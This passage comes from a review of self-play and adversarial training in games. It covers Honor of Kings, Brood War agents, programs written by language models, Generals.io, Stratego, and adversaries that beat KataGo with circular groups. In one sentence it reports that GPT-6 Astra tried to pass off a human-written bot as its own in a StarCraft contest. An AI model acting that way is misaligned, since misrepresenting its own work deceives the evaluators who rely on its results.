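| Zerg | 9% | 96% |

The league had included only Terran against Terran games on another map, so SCC must have learned something more general than how to beat copies of itself in that setting. It had, however, already trained on human replays that included games against the other races. The bot is also a much easier opponent than a professional, who would exploit an unsuitable plan more quickly. But these two points do not explain a jump from 8% to 100%, which is better evidence about play on unfamiliar maps than anything from AlphaStar.

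### More heroes in Honor of Kings

The closest successor to OpenAI Five plays *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map, as in Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that *Honor of Kings* has a smaller map, fewer abilities and items to activate, and shorter matches than Dota 2. Tencent had already trained agents for one-against-one matches. Each hero needed 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

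Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then trained a single network to play 40 heroes in the full five-against-five game. Forty heroes can form about 214 billion pairs of teams, compared with 4.9 million for OpenAI Five's 17, and OpenAI had already found progress too slow with 25. Tencent's answer was to increase the difficulty in stages:

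1. **Fixed teams.** The team divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two balanced teams, using win rates from human games. A separate, smaller network learned each group's match-up by self-play. This took 144 hours.
2. **Merging.** One larger network played in all four settings and learned to reproduce the action probabilities and value predictions of the network that specialised in each. This process, called distillation, took 48 hours.
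3. **Random teams.** The merged network continued with self-play, using line-ups drawn at random from all 40 heroes, for another 144 hours.

The 336 hours amount to two weeks on a cluster of 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a network on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI had done. After 480 hours, it was still about 400 Elo points below the target, which means it would win 9% of games against an agent at that level. With 20 heroes, the staged method took 144 hours, and training on random line-ups from the start took 192. The benefit of training in stages therefore grew with the number of heroes.

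OpenAI found that training with 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, but it measured this only early in training. Tencent's result suggests that the slowdown gets worse later, at least for a small network. Tencent's final network had 17 million parameters, compared with 159 million for OpenAI Five, and nobody has shown whether a larger one could have trained successfully on random line-ups from the start.

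Tencent also changed PPO to deal with stale data. Ordinary PPO sets no limit on the penalty when a bad action has become more likely since the agent played the game. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the old one to choose an action with an advantage of −1, PPO's objective for that action is −10, so a few such samples can dominate an update. Tencent's version stops the objective at −3, and samples beyond that limit don't affect the update. This change improved the agent's rating in a comparison on the 40-hero game.

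Tencent also needed a new way to choose heroes. OpenAI Five's drafting program could look up every possible pair of teams, but Tencent had 214 billion pairs, too many for that to be practical. Tencent trained one network to predict which line-up would win and another to judge incomplete drafts, then used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising sequences of choices instead of all of them. This method won 68% of games against one that picked the heroes with the highest win rates.

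Over ten weeks in early 2020, the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams, who were encouraged to vary their strategies. In May, Tencent let top-ranked players challenge it for five days, and it won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. OpenAI Five won a larger share of its Arena games, but the Arena was open to anyone and had about a ninetieth as many matches.

Players could challenge Tencent's agent repeatedly and received an in-game title and rewards for winning, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. If an easy trick had existed, the win rate would probably have dropped much further. But the agent lost 14,767 games, enough that a few players could have found a difficult trick that kept working.

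The agent played a less restricted game than OpenAI Five, since people could buy any item. The hero pool was still incomplete, with 40 of the game's 101 heroes at the time. A team choosing from that pool can form about one in 120 of the full game's line-ups, compared with one in 27,000 for OpenAI Five in Dota 2. The agent acted at close to human speed, with a response time of 193 milliseconds and an average of 80.5 actions a minute, compared with 80.3 for top players. It is therefore better evidence than OpenAI Five that self-play can reach professional level in this type of game without limiting it to a tiny set of characters.

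### A network for Brood War

*Pluto*, one of the newest agents, plays *StarCraft: Brood War*, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft. For years, the strongest Brood War programs were mostly hand-written. Pluto uses a single neural network, trained by self-play reinforcement learning, to control everything from the economy to individual units for all three races. According to its repository, none of its play is scripted. The network chooses an action about four times a second and runs on an ordinary gaming GPU.

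Pluto also adapts between games, which the 2019 agents did not. It records how each of its openings has done against each opponent and chooses among them with a bandit, a rule that balances repeating successful choices against trying others. A player who finds a plan that beats one opening may therefore soon face a different one. Switching openings does not help against a weakness they all share, and the network itself stays the same.

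Pluto would be an important result if it is strong, because a single agent plays all three races, whereas AlphaStar used a separate agent for each. So far, Pluto's developers have released only a test version, without ratings, match results or the amount of computing it took. They also don't state in the repository whether they used human games at any point in training, so Pluto doesn't yet show whether an agent can learn StarCraft entirely without them.

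### Programs written by language models

Language models offer a different way to produce a StarCraft player. Early attempts had the model choose actions during the game. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) gave models a memory of successful games. The best of them, GPT-4o mini, won 30% of 40 games against a built-in bot one level below elite. It was the newest model tested, but it came out in 2024, so the result is little evidence of what current models could do.

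In more recent work, the model writes a program beforehand, which then plays without the model's help. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) introduces a test called Gauntlet, which gives a coding agent a description of the game, a raw interface and an empty file. The agent can play any number of practice games and decides when to stop. The finished program then plays 16 games with maps and starting conditions that the agent has not seen.

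In three sessions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games against the strongest cheating bot. The programs that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 wrote for this level lost every game. At the elite level, Fable 5's programs won 59% of their games on average, and Astra's three won 12, 16 and 16 games.

During the sessions, the agents investigated how their programs played. In one session, the agent noticed that its program had won only just before the time limit. It repeated the game with extra logging and found that the army was wandering around instead of attacking because the program had no record of any enemy buildings. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the program won the same game in a third of the time. But more work did not always help. Twelve minutes into one Astra session, the agent had a program that won all 16 games, but it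 kept editing, and the final version won 12.

The range of opponents a program could beat depended on which ones its author had practised against. Astra's best program for the cheating bot won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, but its programs for the elite level won none or one of six games at Insane. Self-play avoids this limit because the agent always has an equally strong opponent.

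*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) set a harder test in Brood War. Each model had one hour to write a Protoss program, starting from one that could only gather minerals, and could practise against the human-written programs it would later face. Each model wrote five programs. GPT-6 Astra came first among the nine models, but its programs won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, three of the best human-written programs.

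Neither test's results can be compared directly with AlphaStar's, because all the opponents were programs. People adapt when they notice a weakness, while a built-in bot can fall for the same attack every time. SCC's results give a rough sense of the difference. An early version that had trained for 39 days lost two of five games to a Grandmaster, yet the final version beat the strongest cheating bot in at least 96 of every 100 games. Beating that bot therefore doesn't prove Grandmaster level. The low StarSkirmish scores also don't prove that the models have reached their limit, since the models had only an hour and their opponents' developers had far longer.

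*An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to use a human-written bot in place of its own in a StarCraft contest.

McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its program was still losing. This fits what the leagues showed about strong opponents, but it is only a correlation across nine models, and better models may choose better practice. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs and still finished close to third place.

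## Generals.io and Stratego: self-play without a league

DeepMind used three quarters of the AlphaStar league's hardware for exploiters, but two recent programs reached the top level in their games without a league or any stored opponents. One plays Generals.io, a simple online strategy game, and the other plays the board game Stratego. Both games have hidden information, where plain self-play should be most likely to cycle through strategies without improving.

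### The inner and outer loops

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) divides this kind of training into two loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning against whatever opponents it gets. The outer loop selects those opponents by controlling which policies enter the pool, when new ones are added and how often each one plays. OpenAI Five had a modest outer loop, which supplied past versions of the agent as opponents for 20% of its games, while AlphaStar's was a league. Plain self-play needs no opponent selection, because the only opponent is the current policy.

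Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the scheme that AlphaStar's league builds on, is a general form of the outer loop:

1. Play all the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a matrix.
2. Solve the matrix for a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of the policies.
3. Train a best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat, until a best response no longer gains anything.

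In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper, which beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-policy pool is to play paper every time. The next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. Nothing beats that, so the process stops. Plain self-play would have gone back to rock after scissors, but PSRO still has rock in its matrix.

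The process needed only three policies here, but in a large game each new policy takes an entire reinforcement learning run. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that PSRO and fictitious play can both need a great many such runs. They argue that a well-tuned inner loop may do as well on its own.

### How regularisation can stop the cycling

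Their argument rests on regularisation, which here means a penalty that keeps the policy close to some reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the method they start from, each update chooses the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the expected value of the policy's actions. The second penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, such as one that chooses every action with equal probability, and α sets the strength of this penalty. The third penalises distance from the previous policy, so a larger η allows bigger steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

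Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term matters. If a policy plays rock slightly too often, the most valuable action against it is paper, so the update moves towards paper and not towards the balanced mixture. The policy circles the equilibrium, and each step takes it slightly further out. The penalty adds a pull towards the centre. For a policy that starts close to the balanced mixture and plays itself, the formula gives these results:

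| Penalty strength α | Step size η | Change in distance from equilibrium per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | +1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | +5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −23% |

The same penalty that works with small steps fails with large ones, so the two settings have to match.

The penalty also keeps the policy away from the equilibrium when the equilibrium differs from the reference policy, as it does in most games. Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other. With a uniform reference, the policy eventually chooses the better action only 73% of the time if α is 0.1, but almost always if α is 0.01. Training can therefore begin with a strong penalty and large steps, then reduce both.

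DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, changed the reference instead. It found a solution to the penalised game, used it to update the penalty, and repeated the process, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*.

PPO's entropy bonus and clipping already do roughly what the two penalties do. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play had a similar form, with the imitation agent as the reference. It may have stabilised training as well as preserving human strategies, though DeepMind did not test this.

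Some theory supports the approach. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that a policy gradient method can approach a regularised equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best version produced during training, which may not be the last one.

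### A test with exact exploitability

Researchers can't calculate exploitability for StarCraft II or Dota 2, so Rudolph and colleagues used five games small enough to search completely. One was the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The other four were versions of noughts and crosses or the connection game Hex, played on nine cells with the opponent's moves hidden. Even these games have between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to act.

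The comparison covered seven methods. PPO, MMD and PPG were ordinary policy gradient methods. The others were PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, DeepNash's method, and one based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard technique for solving poker. Each method tried 50 combinations of settings on each game, with three runs per combination. The five best combinations then got ten fresh runs each, bringing the total to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

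The three ordinary methods had the lowest exploitability, at about the same level. Neural fictitious play and DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases, while PSRO did poorly in most games. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Many earlier comparisons may therefore have understated PPO's performance because they used too little regularisation.

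Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original version of PSRO, and all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. Some of the team had developed MMD, and they ask readers to check how they tuned the competing methods. They did not test a league with exploiters like AlphaStar's.

A policy can also be less exploitable than its rivals and still be clearly beatable, even on a board with nine cells. When the team checked its version of MMD in one form of hidden Hex, a trained opponent could still gain about 0.20 per game, which means winning about 60% of games.

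### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until that piece fights. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, write that most strong players had left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the top players it met.

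Sokota and colleagues trained their own program, Ataraxos, from scratch by self-play, using one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. They gradually reduced the regularisation on both networks during training. The program stayed weak if they did this too slowly. Reducing it too fast brought quick gains, but the policy then stopped trying different actions, had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit.

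Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and received extra money for each win or draw, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. The match was a much harder test of repeated play than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

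The team also tested a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, in four series of 50 games:

| Opponent (world rank) | Version of Ataraxos | Won–lost–drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | Network only | 29–17–4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | Network only | 36–12–2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Network only | 26–21–3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31–14–5 |

The network's narrow win over Niemeijer could easily be luck. The version with search did better in the second series, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

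Unlike OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, Ataraxos searches before each move. Another network, trained on its self-play games, generates many guesses at the hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out the possible moves from each guess, then makes one more regularised update for that decision only. In ordinary Stratego, search added about 120 Elo points, enough to win two thirds of games against the network alone.

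The search also depends on regularisation. Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the program fell about 360 points below the network playing without search. It had learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

Training cost less than $8,000 and took about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, which Sokota and colleagues estimate cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train. They removed several parts of their training method one at a time and found that the fading regularisation mattered, but they report no test of adding past opponents.

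The same approach produced the best results so far in the cooperative card game Hanabi. But the players were copies from the same training run, so this isn't evidence that Ataraxos can cooperate with partners it didn't train with.

### Generals.io

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Two players spread armies over a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and each tries to capture the other's general, which is hidden by fog. Captured land and castles produce more troops. A scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has, but not where they are. Each player can make one move per half-second turn, so fast reactions help much less than in StarCraft.

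Straka had already built one agent for this game. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, his account of the project from Charles University, explains that the earlier agent first learned by imitating people and then improved through plain self-play. It developed an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. After he added a shaped reward and a pool of three past opponents, the agent reached the top 25 on the public ladder. He thinks the reward produced most of the improvement.

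The new agent uses none of these aids. It starts from random parameters, plays only its current self and receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Its network is a transformer with 15 million parameters, about a tenth as many as OpenAI Five's. Training took seven days on four GPUs. Based on the settings Straka and colleagues list, it covered about 40 billion turns, or 630 years of play at normal speed.

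#### Getting the first wins

An agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so it gets almost no useful reward. OpenAI addressed this problem with shaped rewards, and DeepMind used human games. Straka and colleagues instead placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart at first and increased the distance in five stages, up to the 17 to 28 steps of a full game. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against a random opponent. This curriculum still requires some human knowledge, but it doesn't tell the agent how to play.

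#### Averaging the parameters

The agent that plays people is a running average of the versions produced during training:

average_new = 0.999 × average_old + 0.001 × current parameters.

The averaged network covers roughly the last thousand training iterations, or about four hours. In three large runs, it was weaker than the latest version for the first few thousand iterations, when it still contained a lot of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000, it was stronger at every check, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Its lead at the end was 32 points, which means winning about 55% of games.

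Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged policy retains skills against opponents that the current policy no longer meets. If so, averaging would partly replace an opponent pool while adding almost no computation. But averaging parameters is different from averaging strategies, which is what fictitious play does, and the gain could also come from smoothing out noisy updates. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

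#### Training on the most informative moves

Agents keep playing long after a game is effectively decided, and those moves teach them little. The final agent therefore trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative. To test this, the team trained five agents at each of four settings for 24 hours:

| Moves kept | Training iterations | Average Elo | Lowest and highest run |
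|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,669–2,133 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,859–2,007 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,763–1,989 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,721–1,796 |

Filtering helped mainly by making each iteration faster. After the same number of turns, the agents were about equally good. Keeping only 25% gave the best average but also the worst single run, so 50% might be safer for a team that can do only one run.

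#### Rewards and other settings

A shaped reward for having more land and troops still helped in smaller runs, with four agents trained on each type of reward. The agents trained with it led by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and 90 after 48. At 48 hours, two of the four pairs were level, but the shaped agent was still well ahead in the other two. The team expects the lead to shrink further with more training, which is plausible but untested.

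Three schedules for reducing the learning rate and the entropy bonus gave similar results, with one run each. The exact schedule may therefore matter less than Sokota and colleagues found in Stratego.

The team also looked inside the network and found that one component tended to focus on the hidden general's probable location. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the general, the component focused on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The agent seems to have developed this ability from winning and losing alone, whereas ROA-Star learned a similar ability to infer what its opponent was hiding with the help of a special reward.

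#### Results against people

The same version played on the public ladder for two months in 2026. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%). Including a few later games, its record against the two strongest human players was 189–67 against Mithraaaa and 32–18 against the other. Both knew they were playing a program, and Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a weakness. The agent can fairly be called superhuman at the two-player game.

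Straka's team published its code, other people built on it, and by the time he wrote his account the agent had dropped from first to second on the ladder.

### Where the choice of opponents may still matter

These results don't show that AlphaStar could have done without its league. Generals.io has one kind of unit and at most 4,761 possible actions per turn, compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft II, so it has far fewer distinct strategies for an agent to overlook. Moving the generals closer together lets an agent win by luck, but a StarCraft agent still has to complete a long series of steps to use a Banshee, however near the enemy is. Generals.io experience is also much faster to generate. The team's simulator can run over 40 million turns a second on one GPU, while each AlphaStar agent generated about 25,000 steps a second with far more hardware.

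Straka and colleagues also did not train a version of their Generals.io agent against a pool of past opponents, which would have been the most relevant comparison. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a pool would have made the agent stronger or reduced forgetting. In DeepMind's ablation, training only against the latest version barely lowered AlphaStar's rating but led to much more forgetting.

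The researchers also did not measure exploitability or train an opponent to beat the finished agent. Hundreds of games against excellent players make an easily found weakness unlikely, but they don't show how well a program could do against the agent if it searched for weaknesses over millions of games.

A study of a card game provides more direct evidence that the choice of opponents matters. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player version of Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws an Exploding Kitten and cannot defuse it loses. The agents played opponents from a pool of fixed players and their own past versions. One training recipe differed from the baseline only in reserving at least 40% of opponent choices for the fixed players.

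Agents trained with this setting did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but placed 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents. A ranking based on league results would therefore have favoured agents that did worse against these outsiders. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were also common. They occurred in 15% of trios from the top 20, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

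The random player and the rule-based bot were also in the training pool, so only the two language models were new opponents. Both were weak, losing to the trained agents by 8.5 to 1 and 6.5 to 1. The extra practice may mainly have taught the agents to exploit poor play, which even a perfect equilibrium strategy need not do. Ananda Kumar's result is therefore good evidence that league rank can mislead, but it only weakly supports the idea that training against fixed opponents would help against a strong, unfamiliar one.

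## Superhuman Go programs beaten by trained adversaries

Researchers have searched far more thoroughly for weaknesses in Go programs than in Dota 2 or StarCraft II agents by training opponents to exploit them. They found that a program can beat every human professional and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that plays Go badly.

### An adversary for one opponent

The idea comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned physical contests by self-play. Those robots were below human level, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very good.

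To rule that out, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero did. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out continuations. Players measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves. Without search, the 2022 network they attacked played like a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it played far better than any human.

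The team froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it, starting from random parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to copy it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An attacker therefore needs to run KataGo on any position, but doesn't need to see its parameters.

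An adversary that starts out playing randomly learns little from losing to a superhuman opponent, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo. It moved on to later versions when it won often enough, and then played against KataGo with more and more search.

The first adversary was trained for 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while stray adversary stones still stood in its territory, and under the computer rules it got no points for that area. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing whenever a pass could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

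A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a weakness that was much harder to fix. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put it at 10%, because they estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

### The circular group

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring and wins.

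Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur would make the right move almost every time.

Searching further helped KataGo, but not enough. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
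|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin, the world's strongest player, received two stones and extra time for his 2026 match with KataGo. He won 2–1.

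The adversary also beat two superhuman programs it had never played before, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used the same strategy on several others. The problem does not depend on KataGo's design either. Wang and colleagues cite separate work by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 90% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

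The adversary plays very badly against ordinary players. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted his replies as if he were KataGo, but the team doubts that it would have won with a better model of him.

The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. This seems to conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, which holds that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies. The two are compatible if the adversary belongs to the wide middle range of skill, where specialists are common, but then a program near the top is less protected against weaker specialists than its rank suggests.

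### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was already forming, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. The last column of the table gives the compute that went into the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defender's own:

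| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
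| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By training on attack positions, KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, but new adversaries found slightly different ones. One adversary found an unrelated mistake, called the "gift", in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers who trained the adversaries, KataGo's developer says that this rule almost never matters and that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The gift is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily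 than it fixes the rings.

Tseng's team then alternated between attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained on a mix of 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% self-play, and then a new adversary trained against the result. After nine rounds, the defended network could beat every earlier adversary, but the next adversary still won most games at 4,096 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made KataGo harder to attack. It also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, as the original undefended network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

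Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. More rounds of attack and defence might therefore work if someone finds a way to produce varied attacks using less compute.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, because a transformer can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top professionals. An adversary still beat it with a ring, and the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining. Adapting the original adversary took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer.

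Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability and that self-play is a likely candidate. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because both networks had much in common besides self-play.

### How self-play leaves blind spots

Self-play trains a network on the positions its own games produce. If a certain kind of ring of stones appears in one game in a million and the network always misjudges it, correcting the mistake would change the result of at most one self-play game in a million, so training provides almost no signal to correct it. An opponent that can steer every game towards such a ring will win nearly every time.

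The two copies also share the mistake. Because both rate the ring as safe, one copy doesn't try to surround it and the other doesn't protect it, so neither gets the evidence that would change its estimate. Search doesn't reliably supply that evidence either, because the same network suggests which moves to search and judges the positions they lead to.

KataGo's training fits this explanation, because the network could evidently learn about rings but had seen too few of them. A comment under the forum post *Go has been un-solved* reports that the network's judgements of rings changed dramatically within two months, once a few tenths of a percent of games started with rings on the board. The commenter infers that such positions had previously been much rarer.

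The network also can't work out the answer from ordinary groups, which rarity does not explain. KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives part of the reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, and players can use a rule of thumb to tell a real eye from a false one by looking at its corners. The rule works for nearly all groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. People are also fooled at first but usually understand after a few examples. The network needs many, and rings differ in size, contents and the number of empty points each side has left, so there are far too many combinations to cover.

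This explanation depends on missing data, which can also occur without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The original adversary then played each network from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against the purely convolutional network, which had never trained by self-play. Imitating people evidently leaves the same gap, presumably because rings are rare in human games too.

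The adversary won only 24% of games against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, so the network's design seems to matter. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng's results show that a defence can be much less effective against an adversary trained to beat it.

### KataGo since 2024

Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the research problem unsolved, because some unusual combination can always defeat a network that has learned only from examples.

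Volunteers continue to train KataGo. Its website lists almost 93 million training games and a new strongest network, posted in March 2026. According to the site, the networks' ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. A weakness that they all share would hardly affect those ratings.

KataGo has since released transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that they misread fewer complicated fights, but it reports no test against rings. The newest KataGo network with a published result against a newly trained adversary appears to date from May 2024. The current networks are probably harder to beat in this way but are unlikely to be immune.

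Other training methods might leave agents with fewer exploitable weaknesses. Both Wang's and Tseng's teams suggest training populations of agents, as in AlphaStar's league, and using the regularised self-play behind DeepNash, but neither team tried these methods on Go. *GARIP* (2026) tested DeepNash's method and a close relative on the Coin Game, a small two-player test environment, and found both much harder to exploit than self-play without a reference policy. But in tests on small board games, plain self-play beat the two regularised methods, winning 59% of games against one and 67% against the other. The extra robustness may therefore come with some loss of playing strength.

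### What carries over to Dota 2 and StarCraft II

AlphaStar's main exploiters served much the same purpose as the Go adversaries, but they were kept close to human play, had only about a day between resets and faced opponents that were still learning. The Go adversary that learned to exploit ring-shaped groups started from random play, was not pushed towards a human style and trained at length against a fixed opponent. It could also use that opponent's network in its search. An exploiter's failure to beat AlphaStar is therefore weak evidence that a Go-style adversary would fail.

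The nine rounds of attack and defence resemble a very small league. They show that an agent can learn to beat every exploiter it has met and still lose to the next one, which must also be possible for AlphaStar. But AlphaStar's league had hundreds of exploiters, many with different aims, and included them from the start. Nobody knows whether that would have prevented a weakness like KataGo's.

Success against people is also weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before their attack. OpenAI Five's public Arena was a far shorter test. Close results between agents are also weak evidence that they are equally hard to exploit. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched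 agents could differ by 28 points against an attacker trained to beat them, though it used only one training run per defender.

We can only guess how badly OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would do against such an attacker. Both play without search, and KataGo without search lost every game. But a Go adversary sees the whole board and can set up its trap one move at a time, while an adversary in Dota 2 or StarCraft II would have to do this in real time with much of the map hidden. A program's trick might also be too fast or too precise for a person to carry out.

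The compute needed for an attack is just as uncertain. If the 10% figure from Go applied to OpenAI Five, the attack would take about 77 petaflop/s-days, half of what OpenAI used to train Rerun. Rerun beat OpenAI Five, but that doesn't count as an attack of this kind, because Rerun was probably the better player. Wang and colleagues look for an adversary that beats its target but loses to players the target can beat. A researcher could try to train such an adversary against DI-star's public StarCraft II agents.

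## Self-play in driving and drone racing

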